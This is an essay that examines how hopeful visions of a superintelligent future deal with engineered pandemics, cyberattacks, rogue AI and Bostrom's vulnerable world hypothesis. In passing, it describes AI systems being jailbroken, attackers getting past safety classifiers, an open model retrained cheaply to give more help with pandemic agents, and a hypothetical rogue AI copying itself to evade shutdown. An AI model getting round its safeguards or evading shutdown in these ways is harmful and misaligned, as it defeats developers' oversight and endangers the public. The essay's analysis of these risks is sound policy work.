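# How optimistic visions of a future with superintelligent AI deal with bioweapons, cyberattack and rogue AI

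## What a good outcome with AI leaves unsolved

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence expect it to match, and then pass, human ability at nearly every task, possibly within the next decade or so. Some of them have tried to describe what life would be like afterwards if things went well. A *post-AGI depiction* is any piece of writing that does this, whether essay, scenario, novel or worldbuilding entry (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for AI at that level). In the well-known essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicts that AI will let biologists and doctors make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), add that there might be enough wealth for everyone to live in a way that today's billionaires would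 envy.

Suppose the optimistic visions of AI come true. Doctors can cure cancer, and anybody can cheaply rent an AI adviser that knows more biology, chemistry and programming than any living expert and will plan and supervise weeks of work. Billions of people have such an adviser, and one of them wants to kill as many of the others as he can. This outcome leaves open the question of what would stop him.

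Until now, few people have had both the motive and the ability to commit mass killing, and this has helped protect everyone else. Amodei makes this point in a later essay about the risks, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a stable temperament, while someone who wants to release one usually has none of these. There have been exceptions. The mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. If everyone had an expert AI adviser, an angry loner would gain a virologist's ability without a virologist's reasons to hold back.

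Amodei thinks the best objection, which he seldom hears, is that perhaps very few would-be attackers would go through with a biological attack, because the work would take months of patience, would quite likely infect the attacker, and offers little to someone with military fantasies. He grants that this may be true but calls it flimsy protection, since it has to fail only once. Nobody has good data on this. How much AI adds to attackers' ability is also disputed. According to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds substantial uncertainty about how far today's AI raises the real-world risk, because making such weapons involves practical barriers that advice alone doesn't remove.

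### Misbehaviour and misuse

Much of the public argument about AI concerns a different danger, that AI itself will turn on people. A *rogue AI* is an AI system acting outside the control of anyone entitled to control it. For example, a system might copy itself onto computers its developer doesn't know about and keep working there after the developer tries to shut it down. Researchers call the work of getting a system to do what its makers intend *alignment*, and rogue AI is the main thing they hope it will prevent. In misuse, by contrast, the system does what its operator wants, and the operator wants something terrible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an international expert panel, covers the two in separate chapters, with cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions.

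Amodei uses a thought experiment to separate the risk that AI is hostile from the risk that people misuse it. He imagines that a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appears around 2027. A national security adviser would worry about whether the country was hostile. Even if its people did whatever their clients asked, making it in effect "a country of mercenaries", the adviser would still worry about who would hire them.

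*Residual catastrophic risk* is the chance of mass death or collapse that remains once AI does what its makers intend. One example is a doomsday cult getting a working virus design from a perfectly obedient AI system. Stolen AI is hard to classify as either rogue AI or residual risk, because nobody entitled to control it does so, yet it may still obey the thief.

Some writers think the usual emphasis is backwards. Michael Nielsen, in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), argues that the basic question is how much power a superintelligence gives its user or itself. *Superintelligence* here means AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. The Go program AlphaGo Master did this in one narrow field, playing so far above the strongest humans that Ke Jie, one of the best players ever, called it a god of Go. A superintelligence would have a similar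 advantage over specialists in virology, cryptography, chip design and almost every other field at once. Nielsen argues that it could do enormous damage on behalf of a group like Aum Shinrikyo without ever disobeying anyone.

He is surely right about the size of the harm. But the distinction between human misuse and rogue AI still matters when choosing a remedy, and he perhaps plays it down too much. Police who monitor laboratories might catch a cultist but would do little about a program spreading between data centres, while better alignment might stop the program but leave the cultist free to look for help elsewhere.

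### Why obedience does not settle it

AI companies can make their systems refuse dangerous requests, and they already do. Anthropic trains its models never to help with biological weapons, and since mid-2025 it has also run a classifier, a separate program that detects and blocks dangerous answers. Amodei puts its cost at close to 5% of the expense of running some models. He concedes that users can "jailbreak" every model, which means getting it to break its own rules, but reports that the classifiers have stood up well to sophisticated attempts. This is a company's account of its own product. The *International AI Safety Report*'s Second Key Update (November 2025) is less reassuring about safeguards in general, reporting that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts could still get past them around half of the time.

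Even very good refusals only protect against misuse of the service that a company runs on its own computers. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes its learned parameters, so that anyone can run and alter it. *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, gives an example from early 2025, when OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek announced models with similar programming skill. DeepSeek released its model's weights, while OpenAI kept its own closed. Anyone who has the weights, including someone who steals a closed model, can run the model without a classifier and retrain it. Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025) cites an experiment by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain an existing open model so that it gave far more help with pandemic agents.

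The Second Key Update put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds, unguarded systems will match the abilities of the best guarded system a year or so later. Misuse of open-weight models is also harder to trace, as IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes in its summary of the 2026 report.

The limits one careful company sets do not bind other developers, and Nielsen lists several groups that would probably choose different ones: national militaries, many open-source programmers, and idealists who think that a machine should tell the truth about everything. Writing in April 2025, he judged that DeepSeek's models had few or no safeguards on biology. Amodei adds that each firm has a small financial incentive to drop its classifiers, since they cost money and no rule requires them. In *If we solve alignment, do we die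 anyway?* (2024), Seth Herd extends the concern to AIs that can improve themselves. He argues that if each obeys its owner, and nobody uses the first one to stop others from appearing, their number will grow and sooner or later some owner will give a dangerous order.

The last problem would remain even if every developer were careful. A system that is very good at research will discover dangerous things along with useful ones, because both depend on much of the same knowledge. Nielsen's example is quantum mechanics, which underlies semiconductors and much of modern biomedicine but also led to nuclear weapons. Nobody could have had the benefits without the knowledge that made the weapons possible. Similarly, a vaccine designer and an attacker both want to understand how a virus evades immunity. So the research ability that cures cancer in the hopeful picture is also the source of the threat,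 and a writer can't keep the cures and leave out the threat.

What Nielsen calls the best sceptical response accepts all of this but relies on other safeguards. Governments could control laboratory equipment, companies could screen orders for genetic material, and police and intelligence services could do their work, all with help from superintelligence. Nielsen admits that dealing with problems as they arise has worked for thousands of inventions, and he expects it to keep working for a while. But he worries that a sudden jump in capabilities may leave institutions no time to adapt. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis states the underlying worry more generally. It holds that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless policing and governance become far stronger than they are today.

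### The threats and who might carry them out

Engineered pathogens come first on most lists of threats. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that a designed disease could spread faster, stay hidden for longer and kill nearly everyone it infected, so that without serious preparation a single release might kill most people on Earth. Cyberattacks are less deadly but already possible. Amodei notes that AI-led attacks have happened on a large scale, some of them for state espionage. Nielsen's worst case is an attack that compromises many systems at once, including electricity, banking, supply chains and nuclear command. Rogue or stolen AI is a threat in itself and could also be used to carry out the other attacks. Incidents with AI agents in 2026 provided some early, much smaller examples.

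The remaining category is weapons that nobody has yet invented. The atomic bomb is a precedent. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US naval academy, told President Truman that it would never go off. Nielsen thinks Leahy was no fool, since two lumps of metal that destroy a city when someone brings them together do sound impossible to anyone who doesn't know the physics. One candidate already visible is mirror bacteria, whose molecules would all be mirror images of the natural ones. They might evade the defences of most living things, and in 2024 a group of scientists warned that someone could plausibly create them within one to a few decades.

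Insect-sized armed drones are another unsolved danger. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that one for every person alive would fit in a single large aircraft hangar. They allow each drone a box of 4 by 4 by 2 centimetres but count its volume as 16 cubic centimetres instead of 32. With the correct volume, eight billion drones would still just about fit.

Drones also illustrate the *offence-defence balance*, which is how hard it is to attack compared with defending against that attack. Building and flying a swarm currently costs much less than stopping one, so the balance favours offence. Amodei thinks attackers also have the edge in biology, because a germ spreads by itself while vaccination has to be organised, but that defenders have a better chance in computer security.

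The simplest case is a lone attacker, followed by a small group. Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, many of them well educated, and some of its leaders were trying to bring about the apocalypse they had at first only predicted.

States have far greater means than loners. An industrial boom could multiply nuclear arsenals, and MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry about a country that acquires a missile shield good enough to let it strike first without fear of retaliation. Samuel Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, ranks war above every other kind of AI misuse, although he says his scores rest on intuition. Amodei, too, is probably more afraid of large established actors seizing power than of loners.

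The last actors are AI systems. The categories overlap a little here, because a person can try to make a rogue AI. Soon after OpenAI launched GPT-4, somebody built a version called ChaosGPT that was meant to be misaligned.

### Why the question is a fair one

It may seem unfair to expect security arrangements from *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Amodei has said he wrote to give people something to fight for. He describes its world as one that has already come through the dangerous period and dealt with its risks, and he later wrote a second long essay about those risks.

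A vision of a good future can leave out the sewers because readers know how sewers work, but there is no agreed way to stop people from destroying the world it describes. Even a vision that isn't a prediction implies that its world could exist and would be good to live in. That world could not last if any one of several billion people were able to destroy it. Whether it would be good to live in depends on how they are stopped, because a life of free inquiry is less appealing if every laboratory and computer is monitored.

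The most common response is to leave these problems to AI, on the view that only alignment has to go right because an aligned superintelligence will solve the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote their paper largely against this idea, though they accept part of it. They agree, for instance, that there is little sense in people searching by hand now for drugs that AI will later find quickly. But they class highly destructive technologies among the challenges that could arrive before there is a superintelligence able to help. Treaties and new institutions take years to set up, and better advice from AI may not shorten that by much. It also matters who gets the advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid technological progress to raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years, though they add that technology can also protect people, and they argue that richer societies spend more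 on safety. Nobody can yet observe whether the added danger or the added protection will prevail, since that depends on timing.

Post-AGI depictions deal with attackers in four broad ways. Some leave the threats out. In others, the authorities watch people closely enough to catch attackers before they act. In a third group, protective technology is so cheap and effective that attacks fail. In a fourth, an AI system has the standing task of preventing catastrophes, including those that other AIs might cause. A writer can combine these answers, but they sometimes conflict. Martin warns that surveillance needed to stop rogue users of AI may expand beyond that purpose, which he lists as one route to a permanent dictatorship.

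## The vulnerable world hypothesis as a test for imagined futures

It is hard to compare these four answers without knowing what each has to achieve, and Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the most useful account of this. The paper is about technology in general and mentions AI only occasionally, but its definitions fit almost any imagined future in which people or machines can do great harm.

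### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Most balls so far have been white. None has been black, which he attributes to luck, because people have not been especially careful about what they invent. They also cannot undo an invention once they have made it.

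Bostrom's main thought experiment starts from a real event. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". He went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough to make one.

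Bostrom's imaginary Szilard sees the danger at once but has no good way to prevent it. To persuade colleagues not to publish, he must tell them why, and each explanation spreads the secret. If he persuades Einstein and then President Roosevelt, and the government bans nuclear physics, it has to close university physics departments without giving a reason. Some of the excluded physicists work out the reason, employees of the secret laboratories talk, and foreign scientists make the same discovery. After a few cities are destroyed, governments try to confiscate glass and batteries, and they enforce the ban with informers, house raids and summary executions. Even in this version, which Bostrom calls optimistic, attackers destroy many cities. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society has collapsed so far that nobody can build a bomb.

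Nothing that people knew in 1933 ruled this out. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 if bought as electricity, so energy isn't what makes a bomb expensive. He also sketches a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and widespread magnesium sands. Its inhabitants hardly know fire, because carbon dioxide puts fires out. Once they know enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, any of them can light the sand, and magnesium burns hot enough to break down the carbon dioxide and release more oxygen. Nielsen has only roughly checked the chemistry, but it seems quite possible for a civilisation to live beside a catastrophe for a very long time without suspecting it, until better science makes it easy to cause.

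### What the hypothesis claims

Stated precisely, the hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". The *semi-anarchic default condition* is Bostrom's name for a world order with three features, all of which the present one has:

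- Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- Limited global governance. Countries have no reliable way of solving problems that require them all to cooperate, least of all where vital security interests are at stake.
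- Diverse motivations. People and states have the wide range of motives familiar from history. Many act largely out of self-interest. A few, whom Bostrom calls the *apocalyptic residual*, would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Today 15 per cent would be about 1.2 billion people. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity, and world output fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression. He set the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the default condition becomes bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic change. He thinks even people who are highly suspicious of government surveillance would accept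 far more of it if it were the only way to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilisation is not necessarily doomed, because the hypothesis makes an exception for a world that leaves the default condition. An author can therefore accept the hypothesis and still depict a good future, provided they explain how the world left that condition.

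### Four kinds of vulnerability

The easy bomb is what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to bring civilisation down. How easy it has to be depends on how much damage each attack does. If five semi-skilled people could build one bulky, fairly small nuclear device in a year, most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom doubts whether this would count as a Type-1 vulnerability. If the same five people could instead spend the year making a germ that kills billions after a single release, he would expect civilisation to be destroyed within a few years.

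In a Type-2a vulnerability, the danger comes from powerful actors with ordinary motives. Bostrom's example is an altered Cold War. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could hit back after a surprise attack, partly because neither could find all of the other's missile submarines. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches very hard to detect, whichever side struck first would have survived almost unharmed, so each would have had reason to strike first even if neither wanted a war. The missile shield that worries MacAskill and Moorhouse would create the same temptation. Bostrom adds that a race to build superintelligence could work in a similar way, if a leading developer had to choose between launching an AI before it was safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

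A Type-2b vulnerability involves a great many actors who each do slight damage, and none of them needs to be malicious. In Bostrom's example, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is, so ordinary driving, farming and manufacturing heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3. Bostrom guesses that at least half the world's population would take a harmful action if it saved them a small share of their income, perhaps less than 1 per cent.

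The last type, Type-0, is an unforeseen accident. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield 6 megatons, or 8 at most. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing. Twelve years earlier the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues had calculated that it would not. Bostrom thinks it was lucky that the mistake was in the calculation of the bomb's yield and not in the one about the atmosphere. As a pure case of Type-0, he imagines a physics experiment that unexpectedly turns ordinary matter into an exotic form and destroys the Earth. Physicists put the chance of this at practically zero, but their analysis could also contain an error. Even a perfectly united world would go ahead with such an experiment if it wrongly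 believed the experiment was safe.

Most of the usual threats fit this scheme fairly well. A designed pathogen in the hands of a cult is Type-1, and a drone arsenal that rewards the side that attacks first is Type-2a. Rogue AI is harder to place because it could come from an unforeseen flaw in a system everybody thought safe, a race between developers, or one person who builds a hostile system on purpose. These are three different types with different remedies. Nielsen remarks that terms such as "governance" and "diverse motivations" might mean little for lifeforms very unlike humans. That could also be true of AI systems. If billions of AI agents act in the world, some may have motives that no human has, and an analysis of human motives would miss them.

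### Closing a vulnerability and stabilising the world

Bostrom distinguishes two ways of being safe from a dangerous technology. A vulnerability *closes* when protection becomes good and cheap enough to prevent unacceptable damage, or when people lose the ability to make the weapon. The world is *stabilised* when the weapon remains possible and deadly but a change in policing, governance or motives keeps anyone from using it. For example, a cheap vaccine that everyone has taken closes the vulnerability to a particular virus. A police force that catches everybody who starts to make the virus only stabilises the world, and the protection would end if the force went on strike, fell to a coup or grew careless. If no protection is possible, as may be the case with nuclear weapons, the world stays vulnerable and someone has to keep it stable indefinitely.

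He considers four routes to stability:

1. restricting technological development
2. changing people's motives, so that the world no longer contains a large population with the usual human range of them
3. extremely effective preventive policing
4. effective global governance

Bostrom considers it unrealistic to stop invention everywhere, and thinks doing so would be an existential catastrophe because humanity would stagnate forever. He instead favours slowing dangerous lines of research and speeding up protective ones, a policy he calls *differential technological development*. For example, he would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, since slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for making bombs easier to build. Even if every possible technology will be invented eventually, it helps to develop the protection before the weapon. But this policy cannot solve cases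 where protection remains much harder than destruction.

Changing motives looks even less effective against lone attackers. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive a future weapon will be. If it lets an average person kill at least a million people, it may be about as likely to let him kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could therefore lie anywhere within a range of roughly four powers of ten. Halving the number of willing attackers is a change of only 0.3 of a power of ten, or about 7 or 8 per cent of that range. Motives matter much more in a Type-2a case, where only a few states may have the weapon, because a first-strike weapon would be far less alarming if those states felt about each other as Finland and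 Sweden do.

Bostrom also considers several narrower measures. Censors can't prevent someone else from making the same discovery, and controls on materials fail if the ingredients are already everywhere. Threats of punishment don't deter people who are willing to die. Screening laboratory staff could help for the first few years, while making a weapon still takes expert skill, and he thinks this temporary protection might be worth having.

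That leaves policing and global governance. Policing is the main remedy for lone attackers, and Bostrom illustrates how far it might have to go with a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a monitoring device. Governance is the remedy for states that have reason to strike first or to pollute. Some dangers require both, because if one release of a germ could kill billions, a single country that declined to police its citizens would put everybody else at risk. Bostrom argues that the two together would stabilise most vulnerabilities. He calls this a considerable reason for wanting them, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, but leaves open whether the reasons against them are stronger.

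### Questions for an imagined future

A reader can ask of any post-AGI depiction which of the three features of the default condition has changed, how it changed, and which type of vulnerability the change protects against. If none has changed, the author is relying on defences that close every vulnerability as it opens, on luck, or on the hypothesis being false. Each is a respectable position, but they are very different bets, and a reader should be able to tell which one the author is making.

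The type of vulnerability matters because a remedy for one danger may do nothing about another. Suppose a novelist gives every country an incorruptible robot police force. The police can stop lone poisoners, but two governments with first-strike weapons are as dangerous to each other as before. Bostrom thinks stronger domestic control might make this danger worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their citizens. A benevolent world government could settle quarrels between countries and still not know about one person making a weapon in a basement. Neither remedy would prevent a careful, united world from causing a catastrophe by accident. To avoid that, the imagined world needs better prediction, perhaps from a superintelligence, or more patience.

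Many hopeful writers appeal to motives instead, arguing that nobody in a rich and fair world would want to kill everyone. Wealth and good mental health care would surely shrink the apocalyptic residual. But Bostrom's list of people who might use an easy weapon includes ideologues, extortionists, the deluded and people who simply want to see what would happen, and prosperity would not obviously change all of their motives. If one person could use the weapon alone, relying on motives would work only if no such people remained.

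An author may describe excellent institutions without saying whether they existed before the weapon did, so timing is another thing to ask about. Bostrom points out that the superpowers agreed only on limited disarmament despite living for decades in fear of nuclear war. In his worst case, governments have hours or days to react after a blogger turns a new journal article into a recipe for mass destruction.

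### How many attackers a safe world must stop

A hypothetical example illustrates how effective the protection has to be. If one person in a hundred in a world of eight billion could use a weapon capable of devastating civilisation, 80 million people would have that ability. If one in ten million of them tried each year, there would be eight attempts a year. Limiting successes to one in a thousand years would mean stopping all but one in 8,000 attempts, or 99.9875 per cent. A police force that stopped 99 per cent would be exceptionally good by present standards, but an attacker would still succeed every 12 or 13 years on average.

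These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. Bostrom estimates, without data, that plausibly more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no threat would deter. His estimate does not cover how often these people would act. Among 80 million people, there would be at least 80 attackers. If each acted once in 40 years, the world would face two attempts a year and would have to stop 99.95 per cent of them.

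The result depends heavily on how many people can use the weapon. It changes as follows if the rate stays at one attempt a year for every ten million people able to use it, and the target stays at one success in a thousand years.

| Share of people able to use the weapon | Attempts a year | Share of attempts the world must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per cent (800,000 people) | 0.08 | 98.75 per cent |
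| 1 per cent (80 million) | 8 | 99.9875 per cent |
| Everyone (8 billion) | 800 | 99.999875 per cent |

The cheap expert adviser in the hopeful depictions moves the world down this table, and controls on equipment or AI models move it back up. Attempts that fail by themselves count as stopped. If nine attackers in ten gave up or botched the work, as Amodei's imagined objector expects, the authorities would face 0.8 serious attempts a year and would need to stop 99.875 per cent of those. But an adviser that corrects mistakes would reduce the number of botched attempts. The target assumes that one success is a disaster for the whole world. If each success destroyed a single city, civilisation could survive even if the authorities stopped a much smaller share of attempts.

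By the same calculation, reducing the number of attackers helps much more in a world that already stops nearly all of them than in one that stops nobody. Cutting the attempts from eight to four halves the remaining danger in the first world but changes almost nothing in the second, where disaster still comes within months. So kindness and psychiatric care are poor substitutes for protection but quite valuable additions to it. The calculation assumes the attempts are independent, which they probably wouldn't be. Bostrom expects that one spectacular attack would inspire others, and the authorities' failures might also cluster, for instance if an attacker finds a flaw in the monitoring system and publishes it.

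### Whether the urn misleads

An obvious objection to the urn metaphor is that inventions are not separate objects with fixed colours. Nielsen first thought of the possibility of easy mass destruction as a matter of physics and the current level of technology, but later decided that this was too simple. Whether a molecule causes a pandemic depends partly on which antibodies people's immune systems can make. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials, fire engines, building rules and insurers to enforce them. He concludes that what matters is the whole collection of technologies and institutions a society has at a given time, and whether the society is likely to pass through a collection that makes catastrophe almost inevitable.

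Bostrom had already conceded part of this. He suggests that readers imagine balls whose textures give some clue to their colours, elastic bands that pull out other balls along with the first, and many people reaching into the urn at once. The hypothesis as worded withstands the objection fairly easily, because it concerns a set of capabilities and he allows for vulnerabilities that close. But the objection weakens the sense of inevitability that the urn image creates. If a ball's colour depends on which balls people have already drawn, the order of invention matters, and a society could survive inventing things in one order but not in another.

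Nielsen proposes a Friendly World Hypothesis as a rough opposite to Bostrom's, and sees a range of positions in between. Nielsen's hypothesis is that we are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic condition continues. Both hypotheses could be true, because a world that was bound to lose a third of its people, but never everybody, would be vulnerable by Bostrom's standard and friendly by Nielsen's. Nielsen took the friendly view for granted for most of his life, and he complains that many technology enthusiasts treat it as obvious and refuse to discuss it.

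Nielsen accepts that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way. Inventing a cheap way to destroy the world would show that one exists, but not that its invention was nearly inevitable, and using it would leave few people alive to learn from the result. He argues that easy catastrophes could be possible even though none has happened by chance, because chance explores only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange matter, while someone who understands the chemistry can go straight to the dangerous ones. That seems right, so a long, safe past is weaker evidence against easy catastrophes than it looks.

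The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts the evidence on different grounds. When he replied to a draft of Bostrom's paper, many people in technology were claiming that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes or computers, but he had yet to see a data series showing this for any of them. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person working alone could not kill more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who compared a theoretical index of how deadly weapons are with their price. Sandberg found the assault rifle and the nuclear bomb about equally deadly per dollar, and no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

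This is a good reason to distrust claims that the world is already sliding into danger. It is less informative about Bostrom's hypothesis, because a trend based on past weapons would look flat until somebody discovered an easy bomb. Hanson also has a broader worry, which he sums up with the legal saying "bad cases make bad law". People can use improbable disasters to argue for stronger government, but one can also imagine improbable disasters that stronger government would cause, and nobody knows how to weigh the two. Bostrom's published paper mentions despots who could no longer be overthrown and a world government captured by a bad ideology, but it doesn't try to weigh these dangers against the disasters that stronger government might prevent. Hanson suggests getting better at governing in general before deciding on more of it.

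### Looking into the urn first

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom turns to policing only after the black ball has appeared. He wants researchers to map possible technologies and how they lead to one another beforehand, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, so that people can find the dangerous branches and avoid them. He compares this to taking a car with a failed engine to a mechanic, who knows roughly which parts do what and which are likely to break. The owner doesn't need to understand all the engine's thousands of parts or buy a new car.

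Ćirković's idea of mapping the most dangerous technologies is attractive, and he offers it as an addition to Bostrom's proposals. But nobody has seen a civilisation like ours break, whereas the mechanic has seen thousands of broken cars. Ćirković cites methods that aerospace planners use to rank known options, but predicting unknown ones is a different task. He answers doubters by noting that experts have often wrongly declared things impossible, as when Auguste Comte said that we would never learn what stars are made of. He admits that this doesn't prove the map can be made. A good map would also help anyone who wanted to build one of these technologies, a problem that Bostrom's Szilard would have recognised. Bostrom notes that work on assessing risks can itself increase them by producing such information. The mapmakers would have to keep parts of their work secret, which brings back the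 problem of leaks and spies.

Ćirković also thinks Bostrom treats the apocalyptic residual too much like a fixed group. He argues that totalitarian rule creates many of its members, and calls this the Ye Wenjie effect after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, more surveillance could produce more people who hate the world enough to destroy it, which would create demand for still more surveillance. In the sum above, a police state that doubled the number of attempts from 8 to 16 a year would have to stop 99.99375 per cent of them to stay as safe as before. Ćirković relies on Liu's novel and on scholarship about life under such regimes, and has no count of would-be mass killers, so the size of the effect is unknown. It might be small compared with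 what the same surveillance prevents.

### Whether open societies are safer

Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, defends political liberty and rapid, unplanned technological progress even if the hypothesis is true. He assumes that every dangerous invention has an antidote somewhere in the urn, such as a vaccine for an engineered virus. If so, it is safer for many people to draw balls at once. If an urn holds only one black ball and one white ball that neutralises it, drawing them one at a time carries an even chance of getting the black ball first, and drawing both together removes that risk. Faster progress also helps, because it shortens the time between a weapon and its remedy.

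He also distrusts the people who would do the choosing. Officials who try to hold back dangerous research will often hold back the antidotes too. If the United States banned laser enrichment of uranium, the companies that wanted it for power stations would obey, but North Korea would not. He thinks a global surveillance state might well increase the danger it was meant to remove.

The weakest part of the argument is its claim that every weapon has an antidote. After a vaccine is discovered, eight billion people still have to be vaccinated, whereas a virus has to be released only once. Counting only antidotes that are cheap and quick enough to cancel the weapon on arrival would repair the argument, but then it is much less plausible that every weapon has one. At the rate calculated earlier, eight attempts a year with nobody to stop them, a single undefended month gives a roughly even chance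 of at least one attack. Cutting the gap between weapon and antidote from ten years to five would therefore make no real difference, but cutting it to a few days might prevent a catastrophe. Freedom is a better bet when few people can use the weapon at first, because the gap can then safely last longer.

Tabarrok has a strong case against assuming that a danger calls for general surveillance. Protective equipment, better drugs or stronger immune systems could each counter a particular germ without restricting anyone's liberty. Bostrom also recommends targeted measures, but he argues that they cover only some of the possible dangers and may be temporary.

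Nielsen ends up between the two. He no longer trusts that open, aggressive pursuit of basic science should go on forever, but he wants any replacement to keep most of what liberal institutions provide. One obstacle is that markets supply too little safety, because whoever pays for it also protects people who don't. He would like to redesign markets and other institutions so that people profit from building protection first, but he admits he struggles with how to do it.

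## Futures that leave the threats out

The simplest way for an optimistic writer to deal with attackers is to leave them out. Four well-known depictions of the future do this to different degrees: Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, Sam Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024), and the rules and entries of the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* (2022). Amodei, Altman, Bostrom and the institute's staff all know about the dangers. Altman runs OpenAI, Bostrom had already published the vulnerable world hypothesis, and the Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that devotes much of its work to existential risks. They had reasons for leaving the threats out, and some of those reasons are good.

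### How much each author says

Amodei describes the world "if everything goes right". He predicts that doctors will be able to prevent or treat nearly all "natural infectious disease", which excludes engineered diseases. He does not mention bioweapons, cyberattack or stolen AI, although he thanks Kevin Esvelt, the biologist behind the retraining experiment, for reviewing the essay. He mentions rogue AI only in brackets, where he remarks that with an unaligned AI "we're back to talking about risks".

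He says more about threats from states. Even after AI has greatly reduced disease and poverty, he writes, people would still be a threat to each other, and he sees no strong reason to think AI will favour peace or democracy by itself. He proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would get ahead in AI by securing the supply of chips and keeping them from its rivals. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. In Bostrom's terms, this is a response to a Type-2a vulnerability, the danger from powerful actors with ordinary motives. But the strategy offers little protection against a lone poisoner, and a rival who expected the coalition to gain military superiority might be tempted to strike first.

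Altman is much briefer. He expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and the cost of intelligence to fall to near that of electricity. On safety he writes, "We do need to solve the safety issues, technically and societally", and in the same sentence moves on to the importance of spreading access. He then sketches two steps. The first is for developers to solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably act on what people collectively want over the long term. The second is to make superintelligence cheap and widely available without letting any person, company or country hold too much of it. He thinks users should have a lot of freedom within "broad bounds" that society decides on, but he doesn't suggest what the bounds might be or how anyone would enforce them.

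*What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (Ars Technica, 2026) reported that nearly 600,000 people had read Altman's essay, and took its central thesis to be that AI is "all upside". That is a little unfair, because Altman expects whole classes of jobs to disappear and admits that some things will "go really wrong". But he never says which things, so readers can't tell whether he means bad social media feeds or a plague.

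In *Deep Utopia: Life and Meaning in a Solved World*, Bostrom openly assumes that the threats have been overcome. He asks what would give people's lives a point if superintelligence had arrived safely, governments had handled it well, and machines could do everything that people now have to do for themselves.

### A contest that banned catastrophe

The Future of Life Institute ran a contest whose rules required a good outcome. Entrants had to describe the year 2045 in a world where AGI had existed for at least five years, the United States, the European Union and China had kept a steady but uneasy balance of power, and there had been "no major wars or other global catastrophes". Teams from 44 countries, 144 in all, competed for a share of up to $100,000. Each team submitted a timeline starting in 2022, two short stories about a day in somebody's life, answers to a set of questions, and a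 piece of art, music or video.

In a note added to *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, the organisers explained that the rules should direct attention to how the world might avoid catastrophes. Fixing the ending in advance is sensible because a writer then can't stop at a warning and has to invent a way of reaching that ending.

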